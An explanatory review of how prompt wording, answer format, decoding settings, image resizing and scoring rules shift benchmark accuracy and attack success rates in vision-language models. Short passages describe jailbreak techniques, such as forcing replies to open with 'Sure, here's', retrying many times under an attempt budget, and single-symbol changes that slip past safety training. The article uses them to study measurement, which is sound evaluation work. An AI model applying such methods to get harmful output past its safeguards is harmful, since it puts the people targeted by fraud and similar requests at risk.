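# How Prompts, Decoding Settings and Evaluation Harnesses Change Measured Accuracy and Attack Success in Multimodal Models

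## From a test item to a reported score

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images, video or audio as well as text. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items. The main score is usually accuracy for benchmarks of questions, and attack success rate (ASR) for benchmarks of harmful requests. Accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly. ASR is the share of requests for which an attack is judged to have obtained a harmful answer.

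These numbers come from an evaluation harness, software that builds the prompts, calls the model, scores the outputs and aggregates the scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework of datasets, tools and scorers with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Each run needs a configuration, which is a complete set of choices about prompt, input processing, decoding settings and scoring rule. Benchmarks often leave part of that configuration open. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares the life of a benchmark to a game of telephone, because details drop out as other teams reimplement it for their own models and code. The paper draws on experience developing a harness for language models, and a benchmark with pictures has more details that can be lost.

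### An image question with four options

Suppose a benchmark item has a photograph of a road junction, the question "Which sign stands nearest to the cyclist?" and four options: (A) stop, (B) give way, (C) no entry and (D) speed limit. The correct answer is B. The evaluator first decides whether to run the whole benchmark or a subset, and then how to present each item to the model.

The harness fits the item into a prompt template, a text with slots. *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (2026) uses a common layout of four parts: image, question, options and a format instruction. One such instruction is "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." The template in *SEAM* (2025) instead requires step-by-step thinking and a closing sentence that names the best option by its letter, with a guess if no option looks right. In *STEP3-VL-10B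 Technical Report* (2026), the template for one benchmark permits any format as long as the letter follows the words "Final answer:". *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) covers three versions of a question: one with options to select from, one without options, and one that lists the options but requests an answer in the model's own words. The photograph and the correct answer are the same in all three, but picking "give way" from a list is a different task from naming the sign without a list.

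Before the user's message, the model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that may assign a role or a policy. The evaluator may also leave it empty. Chat models also use a chat template, which is particular formatting around each message. A harness can apply each model's own conventions or impose common ones, and practice can vary within a single paper. For example, *VISTA-Bench* (2026) switches off custom prompts for Qwen2.5-VL but keeps the default template for LLaVA-OneVision.

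Image processing has no counterpart in a text-only evaluation. Preprocessing code resizes the photograph and cuts it into patches, which reach the model as visual tokens. *VISTA-Bench* keeps each image between 1,280 and 16,384 tiles of 28 by 28 pixels, or roughly 1.0 million to 12.8 million pixels. If the road sign fills a small corner of the photograph, a low upper limit could blur it before the model receives the image. The evaluator also has to decide where to put the image in the prompt. The STEP3-VL evaluators keep an image where the question text refers to it and otherwise put it first. For video, the evaluator must also choose which frames to extract, and *Promptception* (2025) follows a separate frame-extraction configuration for each model.

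### Decoding, and what temperature does

A model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding settings determine how it uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

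$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Say the model has reached the point where it must give its letter, and only three tokens have any real chance: B with 60%, C with 30% and D with 10%. The formula then gives these chances, rounded to whole percentages:

| Temperature | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

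The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. On this item, a higher temperature lowers accuracy. It raises accuracy on an item where the most likely letter is wrong, because greedy decoding fails on every run and a higher temperature sometimes produces the right answer. The net effect on a benchmark therefore depends on its mix of items.

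Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With top-p at 0.8 and temperature at 1, B and C remain, with chances of 67% and 33%, and D is removed. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, and using the same seed repeats them if everything else stays equal. The length limit is the largest number of tokens the reply may contain. If a model needs 600 tokens of reasoning before it gives its answer letter, a limit of 500 cuts the reply off before the letter appears.

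One of these settings can make others irrelevant. The sample call in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, written for a Gemini model, sets temperature to 0, top-p to 0.95, top-k to 20, the seed to 5 and the limit to 500 tokens. If temperature 0 means strictly greedy decoding, top-p, top-k and the seed have no effect. *VISTA-Bench* specifies temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20, a limit of 16,384 tokens and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. If an evaluator specifies no values, the model provider's defaults apply, and these may differ between providers and models, according to NVIDIA's *Inference parameters*. The UK AI Security Institute likewise lists the default length limit in its harness as model specific.

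Greedy decoding does not guarantee identical outputs, because some randomness comes from outside the sampling step, for example from the way a provider batches requests, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Different providers may also serve the same model with different numerical precision or context length. For models with a reasoning mode, the evaluator must decide how much reasoning to allow. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, disables optional reasoning modes and asks every model for one sentence of reasoning before its answer.

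### From the response to accuracy

The model has now written something like "The cyclist is beside the triangular sign, so B." A parser then extracts the chosen option from this free text. The pipeline in *Tanawpamana* stores the complete response, extracts the final label and compares it with the correct one. When the parser finds no label, the scoring code uses a fallback, which may be to mark the item wrong or to guess. The non-compliance rate is the share of outputs in which the parser finds no label. A benchmark that specifies only "accuracy" leaves both the extraction rule and the fallback to the evaluator.

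Some harnesses need no parser because they count an answer as correct if the model gives the right option a higher likelihood than the others. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that one team scores answers this way while another requires the generated text to match the correct letter. A model that writes "give way" instead of "B" can pass the likelihood test but fail the text match. A strict text match therefore tests whether the model follows the answer format as well as whether it understands the image. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) cites this problem with verbose models as its reason for using a language model to judge answers on some benchmarks.

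Aggregation comes last:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{items scored correct}}{\text{items scored}}$$

The reported score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy items, of which a model solves 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which it solves 40%. The average is 76% over items but 60% over the two categories. Biderman and colleagues note that the text-only benchmark MMLU calls for an average over questions, not over its 57 subjects, and that readers often have to infer which average a published score uses. Averaging over several benchmarks requires another rule for combining their scores. *VisionPsy-Nano* divides the points on one benchmark by 2,800 and on another by 1,000 before it takes an unweighted mean of 17 scores.

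### A harmful request with an image

A safety benchmark item might pair a screenshot of a bank's login page with a request for an email that lures customers to a fake copy. It goes through the same template, image processing and decoding, but the system prompt may contain an instruction to refuse fraud. The provider may also filter the model's inputs or outputs, so the evaluator has to decide whether to test with these safeguards on or off.

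Measuring attack success adds one step, the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the components of an attack for text prompts. An attack may rewrite the request, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". It may also change the system's configuration, including its decoding settings, so temperature can be a background condition in one study while changing it is the attack in another.

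A judge then decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge may be a list of keywords, a classifier, a language model or a person. If $P_i$ is the request, $R_i$ the response and $J$ equals 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, the simplest ASR over $n$ requests is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The parser in the road-sign example had a correct letter to check against, but the judge has only a criterion, which evaluators often leave vague. They may not say whether the email must be good enough to fool someone, how to score a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies a draft, or whether the judge receives the screenshot as well as the text. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard of success that it stands in for. They add that a precise standard can still be useless, such as a rule that calls a response unsafe whenever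 it contains the word "hibiscus".

The name "attack success rate" is also slightly misleading because, as the same researchers observe, it gives the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked. Under an attempt budget of 50, an evaluator may draw 50 responses to the phishing request and count a success if any of them is harmful. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, so the reported rate depends partly on the budget.

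### Random variation and a changed quantity

Scores differ for two reasons. Write $\theta_m(c)$ for the score that model $m$ would reach under configuration $c$ if the evaluator could average over unlimited items and runs. A real evaluation gives

$$\text{measured score} = \theta_m(c) + \text{random error}$$

Statisticians call $\theta$ the estimand and the measured score an estimate of it. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between random error from sampling tokens, which changes the score when the same questions are run again, and random error from drawing a different set of similar questions. Greedy decoding removes most of the token-sampling error but does not reduce the error from the choice of questions. Repeating the runs reduces the first kind of error, and adding questions reduces the second. A confidence interval describes how much error of either kind remains.

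A new setting changes $\theta$ itself. If a model's long-run accuracy is 70% with one prompt and 66% with another, each score measured on 100 items is typically off by four or five points, enough to hide or reverse the gap. With 10,000 items the typical error is about half a point, so the four-point gap remains and is easier to see. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the mistake of comparing different quantities with a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise but would not improve the comparison.

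The same reasoning applies when two models run under two configurations:

$$\theta_A(c) - \theta_B(c') = [\theta_A(c) - \theta_B(c)] + [\theta_B(c) - \theta_B(c')]$$

A table shows the left side. Most readers want the bracket that compares two models under one configuration. The other bracket is the effect of the settings on model B, and its size can't be determined from the table.

Temperature affects how much a score varies from run to run, and it can also shift the average score. Repeating the evaluation averages out the variation but does not remove the shift. Prompt wording is harder to classify. An evaluator who wants to know how a model does with reasonable prompts in general can sample many wordings and average the scores. This is legitimate, but it measures the average over prompts, which may differ from the score on any single prompt.

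An identical configuration is not always the right basis for comparison, either. Zhang and colleagues hold that no setup is best but that evaluators must fix one when they compare models. The International Network agrees for scoring but is less strict about how evaluators generate the answers, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of what the model can do. Choosing a suitable prompt is part of elicitation, which is whatever an evaluator does to bring out a behaviour or ability, such as providing instructions, examples, tools or more reasoning time. Comparing models under one prompt measures something different from comparing each under its best prompt, so the choice depends on the purpose. An evaluator who tries many prompts on the reported items will partly select prompts that scored well by chance, so the Network recommends separate items for tuning and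 for the final score.

### Why the settings matter to users of scores

People use these numbers to rank models, to decide whether to deploy one and to argue for or against regulation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US standards agency issued in January 2026, links sound evaluation to procurement but says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". For safety decisions, underestimating a risk may do more harm than overestimating it. A low ASR from a single attempt is poor evidence of safety if real attackers can retry many times, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous ability look absent.

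Most readers meet the problem in published tables. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the researchers' own models use greedy decoding, while the outside reference models use their published decoding presets. The columns therefore do not share a configuration, though this may well be fair to the outside models. *VisionPsy-Nano* instead runs every model through one harness with the same prompts. Both papers at least disclose these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined over 100,000 public results for AI models of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic field needed to reproduce the score, such as temperature or the prompt template.

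Researchers have four main ways to find out how much the settings matter. They can change one setting, such as the prompt or the temperature, and hold the rest fixed. This isolates the effect of that setting, but only for the models and benchmarks tested and the values chosen for the other settings. They can also rescore saved responses with another parser or judge. Because the responses do not change, any difference comes from the scoring. Rescoring requires complete logs and cannot show what the model would have written under another prompt. Researchers can also compare whole harnesses, which differ in many settings at once. This shows how much two published tables may disagree, but rarely why. Finally, they can keep the configuration fixed and use statistical analysis of small samples to estimate how much a score would change with other items or another run.

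Much of the work on safety settings covers text-only models. Vision-language models also write their replies token by token, so temperature, attempt budgets and text judges work the same way for them. The effects may differ in size, though, because an image gives an attacker another route of attack and the model another way to misread a request.

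## Experiments that change only the prompt

In a prompt experiment, researchers give a model the same images and questions several times and change only the text around them. Researchers first studied the effect of such changes in text-only models, where Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing a prompt's layout could shift accuracy even when the meaning stayed the same.

Evaluators can change a prompt by rewording an instruction, relabeling the options from letters to numbers, requiring only a letter instead of an explanation, or telling the model to play a role. Published effects on multimodal models range from under three points to almost sixty. Much of that spread seems to depend on which of these the researchers changed and which models they tested.

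### Sixty-one prompts on ten models

*Promptception* covers the widest range of prompts, with 61 in 15 categories, two of which apply only to video. The researchers ran them on eight open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using three multiple-choice benchmarks. MMStar has 1,500 questions about single images, MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions across 30 subjects, and MVBench has 4,000 questions about videos. Two of the open models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Molmo-7B, have results only on MMStar.

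The baseline prompt lists the question and options and adds "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other prompts misspell that sentence, put everything in JSON, threaten a penalty, offer a $100 tip, or ask the model to act as a careless student. Across three runs of the open models on MMStar, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points, so a gap of several points between two prompts is not just run-to-run variation.

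The researchers summarised each model with a trimmed mean, which averages its scores after dropping the top and bottom 10%. InternVL2.5-1B, the smallest model, scored 50.0% on MMStar with the baseline prompt, but its trimmed mean was 43.6%. GPT-4o's trimmed mean on MMMU-Pro was higher than its baseline score, at 57.8% compared with 53.5%. According to the paper, the baseline prompt overestimates open models and underestimates proprietary ones. This mostly holds, but Gemini 1.5 Pro is an exception on MMMU-Pro, where its baseline score of 58.3% is higher than its trimmed mean of 57.0%.

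The trimmed mean averages over prompts that the researchers wrote, some of them deliberately unhelpful, rather than the prompts that evaluators normally use. A different set of 61 prompts would give a different average.

The abstract reports deviations of up to 15%, but the full results contain larger ones. Even without the careless-student prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMStar ranges from 47.1%, with a prompt that describes a quiz-show final, to 64.8%, with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. InternVL2.5-1B's accuracy ranges from 28.7%, with a prompt that tells it to be a seasoned politician, to 51.3%, with one that puts headings above the question and the options.

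Some changes that look drastic had little effect. The misspelled instruction ("Ansr with the optin lttr") changed the MMStar scores of nine of the ten models by at most 1.4 points, while the tenth, InternVL2.5-1B, lost 3.5 points. Four prompts introduce the model as an advanced assistant, and removing that introduction changed the scores of InternVL2.5-8B and GPT-4o by at most half a point.

To find the categories that matter most, they calculated how much accuracy varies between the prompts within each one. Six categories stood out for open models:

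- structured layouts such as JSON
- step-by-step reasoning
- hints and expressions of uncertainty
- instructions to explain the answer to a given audience
- role play
- the required answer format

Some prompts lowered accuracy by about nine points. Asking InternVL2.5-38B to work through two lines of reasoning and compare them lowered its MMStar accuracy from 68.5% to 59.5%. Falsely telling InternVL2.5-8B that the answer to 70% of similar questions was C lowered its MMMU-Pro accuracy from 49.5% to 40.9%. For the two proprietary models, all 15 categories exceeded the paper's threshold for high sensitivity, a standard deviation of only 0.78 points.

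### Room to reason before the letter

The largest gains came from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, the four prompts of this kind raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.5% to between 64.6% and 68.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 58.3% to between 64.1% and 65.9%. Most open models lost accuracy with the same prompts, and the paper advises against using them on open models.

That advice is hard to assess because the two groups of models apparently did not receive the same text. The researchers tailored the end of many prompts to the type of model. One ending asks for only the letter, and the other asks for the letter on the last line. The researchers warn against letter-only replies for proprietary models, which suggests that the open models got the letter-only ending. If so, the prompts asked the open models to think step by step without letting them write the steps down.

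Two prompts in the answer-format category allow a fairer comparison, since their wording is the same for every model. Neither mentions reasoning. One demands only the letter, while the other asks for the letter on the last line and so lets the model write something first. These are the accuracies on MMMU-Pro with four options:

| Model | Letter only | Letter on the last line | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
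| GPT-4o | 52.7% | 66.2% | +13.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.7% | 65.8% | +10.1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.5% | 57.7% | −1.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.6% | 45.4% | −4.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.8% | 43.7% | −1.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.8% | 42.3% | −1.5 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 41.0% | 38.4% | −2.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 31.4% | 35.5% | +4.1 |

Allowing GPT-4o to write before answering raised its accuracy almost as much as explicitly asking it to think step by step, which gave 66.5%. This is probably because a model produces each token from the text so far, so written reasoning can inform its choice of letter. The open models mostly did slightly worse when allowed to write first. They may have reasoned badly, not reasoned at all, or written replies that the parser misread. The researchers checked the parser by hand for only two models, InternVL2.5-38B and GPT-4o, and it agreed with a human reader more than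 99% of the time.

The answer format also changes which model scores higher. The open model InternVL2.5-38B beats GPT-4o by 6.8 points when both must give only a letter, but loses by 8.5 points when both may write before answering. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance on 1,730 questions. A leaderboard that used the letter-only prompt would rank InternVL2.5-38B higher, and readers couldn't tell that the ranking depended on one sentence in the prompt.

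This effect also gets confused with others. GPT-4o gained 5.7 points over the baseline on MMMU-Pro with a JSON prompt, but that prompt apparently also included an instruction to reply in the form "Answer:" followed by the letter. A plain prompt with the same instruction gained 7.8 points, so the JSON itself may have contributed nothing.

### Are proprietary models more sensitive?

*Promptception* concludes that proprietary models react more to phrasing than open ones, and suggests that this is because their developers train them harder to follow instructions. The conclusion rests on only two proprietary models, both since superseded, and depends heavily on a few prompts. To show how much, the table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts for five of the models on MMStar, calculated from the accuracies in the paper. The last column leaves out the careless-student prompt, the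 four step-by-step prompts and the prompt that asks for the letter on the last line.

| Model | All 59 image prompts | Without the careless student | Without the reasoning prompts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Molmo-7B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

When every prompt is included, the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, vary most. Without the careless-student prompt, InternVL2.5-1B and Molmo-7B vary more than either of them. When the reasoning prompts are also removed, Gemini 1.5 Pro varies about as much as InternVL2.5-38B, while GPT-4o still varies about twice as much as those two. The claim that proprietary models vary more therefore has some support, but "proprietary" is probably the wrong way to divide the models.

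The careless-student prompt took Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18.3% on MMMU-Pro with four options, where guessing would give 25%. A student who merely rushed would not do worse than chance. The model must have either followed the prompt by choosing wrong answers or often failed to give a usable letter. In the first case, it seems wrong to count the low score as a lack of robustness. The researchers recognise this difficulty, and they report the same ordering of models within each group when the prompts are sorted into encouraging, neutral and misleading ones. However, the encouraging group contains the step-by-step prompts and the neutral group contains the last-line prompt, so both groups still include the effect of giving models room to reason.

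The video results add little to the comparison. The open models answered all 4,000 MVBench questions, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 100 because of cost. With 100 questions, the typical error is about five points. The researchers ran the open models on the same 100 videos and found trimmed means within 2.4 points of those on the full set. This supports using the subset to estimate an average over prompts, but it is weaker support for comparing one prompt with another. The researchers left the video results out when they compared categories for the two proprietary models.

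### Labels, brackets and commas

A multiple-choice prompt also has details that most evaluators wouldn't think to report, such as whether the options start with "A." or "(a)". *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) varied three of these details without changing the wording. It combined four sets of labels, four ways of separating a label from its option, and three ways of separating the options from each other, which made 48 formats. The study tested all 48 on seven open models and five image benchmarks, collecting 6.8 million answers in total.

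To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers used greedy decoding and rotated the options so that each answer appeared in every position. They averaged over the rotations because models often favour certain positions. They then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of each prompt detail from differences between models and benchmarks.

| Detail | Variants | Average effect on accuracy |
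|---|---|---|
| Label | A, a, 1 or I | Compared with lowercase letters, capitals add 6 points and numbers take away 10 |
| Mark after or around the label | colon, dot, one bracket or two | Compared with one bracket, two brackets take away 5 points |
| Separator between options | line break, comma or semicolon | No significant effect |

By these estimates, switching from capital letters to numbers lowers scores by an average of 16 points, even though the question is the same. The effect of format differs widely between models. LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 48 points below its own mean on a benchmark to 28 above, and Phi-3.5 from 59 below to 20 above. Gemma-3 stayed within one point of its mean and Qwen-2.5-VL within three. Each of these figures is an average over 12 or 16 formats, so a single format could be further from the mean.

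Prompt format also changed the models' rankings. On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, LLaVA-OneVision ranked second to last of the seven models when the prompt used lowercase letters, double brackets and line breaks, but first when it used capitals, dots and commas. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, no model led consistently across formats. On MMBench and V\*Bench, Qwen-2.5-VL ranked first in every format, but the order of the models below it changed. Rankings were most stable on HRBench-4K, a benchmark of high-resolution images.

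Much of the most severe accuracy loss came from replies that did not contain a valid label. With numbered options, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 gave no valid replies in some settings, so their accuracy was zero regardless of how well they processed the image. The researchers also capped each reply at the number of tokens needed for a label, which cuts off any reply that opens with "The answer is" before the label. A higher limit and a parser that accepts more answer formats might produce a smaller effect.

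Invalid replies don't fully explain the effect of format on accuracy. When Rosenthal and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which more than 75% of replies were valid, accuracy still depended on the format. Qwen-2-VL always gave more than 75% valid replies, yet its accuracy on A-OKVQA differed considerably between the two formats that reversed LLaVA-OneVision's rank.

### Rewording that changed little

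Other evaluators have found that wording barely affects their results. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model detects that a request is flawed, for example because the text contradicts the image or the image is missing. The model receives no hint that anything is wrong. Three language models then judge whether its reply pointed out the flaw, diagnosed it correctly and dealt with it sensibly.

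The prompt check tested Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5-mini on 300 of the benchmark's 3,146 items, using three versions of the prompt: the original, a formal one and a very short one. Compared with the original, the other two versions changed the share of flaws that a model detected by at most 2.7 points and the combined quality score, which runs from 0 to 100, by at most 2.9. The three models ranked in the same order under every version.

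The ranking never changed, which is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass. With the original prompt, the models detected 55.3%, 30.7% and 18.3% of the flaws, so only a shift of more than 12 points could have changed the order. On the combined score, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5-mini started only 3.1 points apart. The short prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's score and lowered GPT-5-mini's, widening the gap to 7.0 points. On the full benchmark, several neighbouring models are less than two points apart, so a shift of this size could reorder them.

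The check also used only 300 items. At that sample size, a detection rate near 55% has a standard error of almost three points, so the observed shifts could be chance, and a real shift of two or three points could go unnoticed. The choice of items mattered more than the wording. With the original prompt, Gemini-3-Pro detected 37.4% of the flaws on the full benchmark, 6.7 points more than on the 300-item subset.

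*Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents MERA Multi, a benchmark of 18 tasks in Russian with images, audio or video, and ten prompts for each task. The prompts range in tone from a formal request to a command, and only some ask for reasoning. Some of the prompts shifted scores by a statistically significant amount. These shifts may be small, since some tasks have thousands of items and even a small difference can then be significant, but the ten prompts cannot be treated as interchangeable.

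The researchers anticipated this problem and spread the ten prompts evenly over the items of each task, so that each item gets one prompt and the final score is an average over all ten. This takes no more compute than an ordinary evaluation, while running every prompt on every item, as *Promptception* did, takes about 60 times as much. But each prompt is tested on different items. The smallest image task has 339 items, or about 34 per prompt, which is far too few to tell a bad prompt from a hard set of questions.

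### What could reconcile these results

The results probably differ mainly because the researchers changed different things. Li and colleagues varied the tone and length of their prompts, and the judges read the whole reply, so a good score does not require a particular format. The large effects in the other experiments mostly involve the form of the answer, the room to reason, or text that misleads the model. When the *Promptception* team changed none of these, as with the misspelled instruction, the effect was about as small as in the check by Li and colleagues. On this reading, the findings do not conflict. The Russian-language benchmark fits too, because only some of its prompts ask for reasoning, and half of the score on most of its tasks comes from an exact text match, which depends on format.

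The models differ too. In Rosenthal and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 were the least stable, while results for Gemma-3 and Qwen-2.5-VL, both from 2025, hardly changed. Li and colleagues used still newer models. Sensitivity to labels and brackets may be declining in newer models, but an instruction about how to answer could still have a large effect on them. No experiment has run the same prompts on older and newer generations of a model family while controlling for training and size.

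Part of the gap is arithmetic. The distance between the best and worst score grows with the number of prompts, even if a model is no more sensitive. Suppose a model's accuracy under different prompts follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The expected distance between the best and worst prompt is then about

$$1.7\,s \text{ for 3 prompts}, \qquad 4.6\,s \text{ for 59 prompts}$$

Three prompts would therefore show little more than a third of the range that 59 would. Figures such as "up to 15%" or "under three points" are comparable only if they come from a similar number of prompts. The standard deviation is a better basis for comparison because it does not grow with the number of prompts.

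### Why a few words can matter

The most common explanation is that models follow instructions, including bad ones. The careless-student prompt is the clearest support for this, because a score below chance is hard to explain otherwise. The numbered options are evidence of the opposite problem, a model failing to follow an instruction about its reply. *Promptception* claims more broadly that proprietary models vary more because of stricter instruction training and that small models vary more because they have less capacity, but this remains a conjecture. The study did not compare versions of one model with different training, and its only direct evidence on size comes from three sizes of InternVL2.5. The 1B version varied a lot, while the 8B and 38B versions varied less and by similar amounts.

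The effect of format might also come from a preference for certain labels or positions. If a model leans towards "A" whatever the question, changing the labels could remove or strengthen that tendency. Rosenthal and colleagues tested this more directly by rotating the options to cancel out position, and the effect of format remained. They also tried a method that estimates how much a model favours each label and corrects for it. To judge the correction, they ranked seven models by their averages over all 48 formats and counted how many each method put in the right place. On A-OKVQA, the correction placed two models correctly, while the benchmark's ordinary format without correction placed three. On HRBench-4K, the correction placed three and the ordinary format placed one. Exact rank is a harsh criterion when models are close together, but the results suggest that label preference is at most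 part of the explanation.

*Promptception* reports that adding "(A/A/A/A)" to the end of the baseline prompt lowered Molmo-7B's accuracy on MMStar from 55.9% to 35.4%, while none of the other nine models moved by more than 1.6 points. Molmo-7B may have copied the letter A, but accuracy alone is not enough to confirm this.

Changing the prompt format can lower accuracy even on questions where a model strongly favours the correct option. Rosenthal and colleagues sorted questions by how strongly the model favoured the correct option under the benchmark's usual format, then changed the format. On V\*Bench, LLaVA-OneVision lost about as much accuracy on its most confident fifth of questions as on its least confident fifth. Qwen-2-VL lost most on its confident questions, and little or nothing on the rest. These results don't fit the most intuitive explanation, which is that prompts only change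 answers that were nearly tied. On that explanation, almost any change could reverse the order if a model gives B a probability of 41% and C 40%, but an answer at 95% should be safe.

These results count against the simple version of the coin-toss idea. They seem to show that confidence does not protect an answer from a change of format, but they do not establish that confident answers are more fragile. Questions with a strong preference for the correct answer start with high accuracy, so their accuracy can drop much further than that of questions near the bottom. Some decline in the top group is also expected when questions are selected by their score under one format and then tested under another. A better test would select the confident questions with one format and compare two others.

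### Refusals and harmful requests

None of these four experiments measures attack success. Rosenthal and colleagues mention earlier work on text-only models in which changing a single symbol was enough to bypass safety training. Vision-language models could have the same weakness, but accuracy results can't show how large it would be, because the prompt features that affect whether a model refuses may be quite different from those that affect which of four options it chooses.

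Refusals come up only incidentally in the accuracy experiments. GPT-4o sometimes declined to answer a benchmark question for safety reasons, and *Promptception* excluded those questions from its accuracy scores. This is reasonable, since the aim was to measure understanding, not content policy. But a prompt that leads to more refusals is then scored on fewer questions, and if GPT-4o tends to refuse questions it would have answered wrongly, the exclusion inflates that prompt's accuracy. Li and colleagues count refusal as one valid response to a flawed request, and on the full benchmark the models refused between 3.5% and 13.6% of such requests. However, their prompt check covers detection and the combined score, not refusals, and the requests were faulty rather than harmful.

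Safety evaluators also need a different summary of the results. Averaging accuracy over prompts gives a sensible estimate of what ordinary users will get, but an attacker can try every wording and needs only one to work. Suppose an evaluator writes ten versions of each harmful request, and each version succeeds on 10% of requests. The average success rate is then 10%, but the share of requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful answer depends on how the successes overlap. It is 10% if all ten versions succeed on the same requests, 65% if their successes are independent, and 100% if each version succeeds on different requests.

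## Experiments that change how images, video and audio are presented

Many evaluators use the harness's default settings for resizing images and sampling video and audio. In experiments that vary one of these settings and keep the question fixed, benchmark accuracy has changed by as little as 0.1 points and by more than 15. Some settings remove evidence the model needs, while others only change how that evidence is arranged.

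### How a resolution cap erases small print

Suppose a benchmark has a street photograph of 4,023 by 3,503 pixels, about the usual size in HR-Bench-4K, a test of fine detail. The question asks when a shop closes, and the digits on its door are 40 pixels tall. If the harness limits the longer edge to $b$ pixels, it multiplies both sides of the image by

$$s = \frac{b}{4023}$$

With a limit of 1,024 pixels, $s$ is about 0.25 and the digits are 10 pixels tall. The token counts in this table assume one visual token per tile of 28 by 28 pixels.

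| Limit on the longer edge | Height of the digits | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 pixels | about 18,000 |
| 2,048 pixels | 20 pixels | about 4,700 |
| 1,024 pixels | 10 pixels | about 1,200 |
| 512 pixels | 5 pixels | about 290 |
| 224 pixels | 2 pixels | about 56 |

An 8 has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so it needs at least five rows of pixels. At a limit of 512 pixels it has exactly five, which is enough only if the strokes line up with the pixel grid. At 224, the digits 3, 6, 8 and 9 look nearly the same. This detail is lost before the model receives the image, so using a larger model, improving the prompt or enlarging the image again can't recover the digits.

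An evaluator can also put the question inside the image instead of typing it, for example to imitate a scanned exam paper. The model then has to read the same words from pixels, and the resolution cap applies to them too. If the cap blurs the question, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the picture.

### Resizing and tiling

The same cap affects models differently because each has its own way of turning pixels into tokens. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models from the QwenVL and InternVL families. They resized the images of four high-resolution benchmarks to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer edge and kept each model's own image processing. They collected 536,781 usable answers, all with greedy decoding and a letter-only answer format.

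QwenVL models resize the whole image and produce tokens roughly in proportion to its area, from about 37 to 15,000 in this experiment. InternVL models cut the image into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, usually add a small copy of the whole image, and produce 256 tokens per tile. They choose the grid of tiles mainly by the image's aspect ratio, so they enlarge a small image to fill the same tiles as a large one. Increasing the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70.2% of questions.

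The researchers then fitted a formula for the share of wrong answers, $L$, given the size of the language component, $N$, and the number of visual tokens, $R$:

$$L(N,R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

Here $e_\infty$ is the error that remains however large $N$ and $R$ become, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in error. For QwenVL, the median $\beta$ is 0.17, so each doubling of the number of tokens reduces the last term by about 11%.

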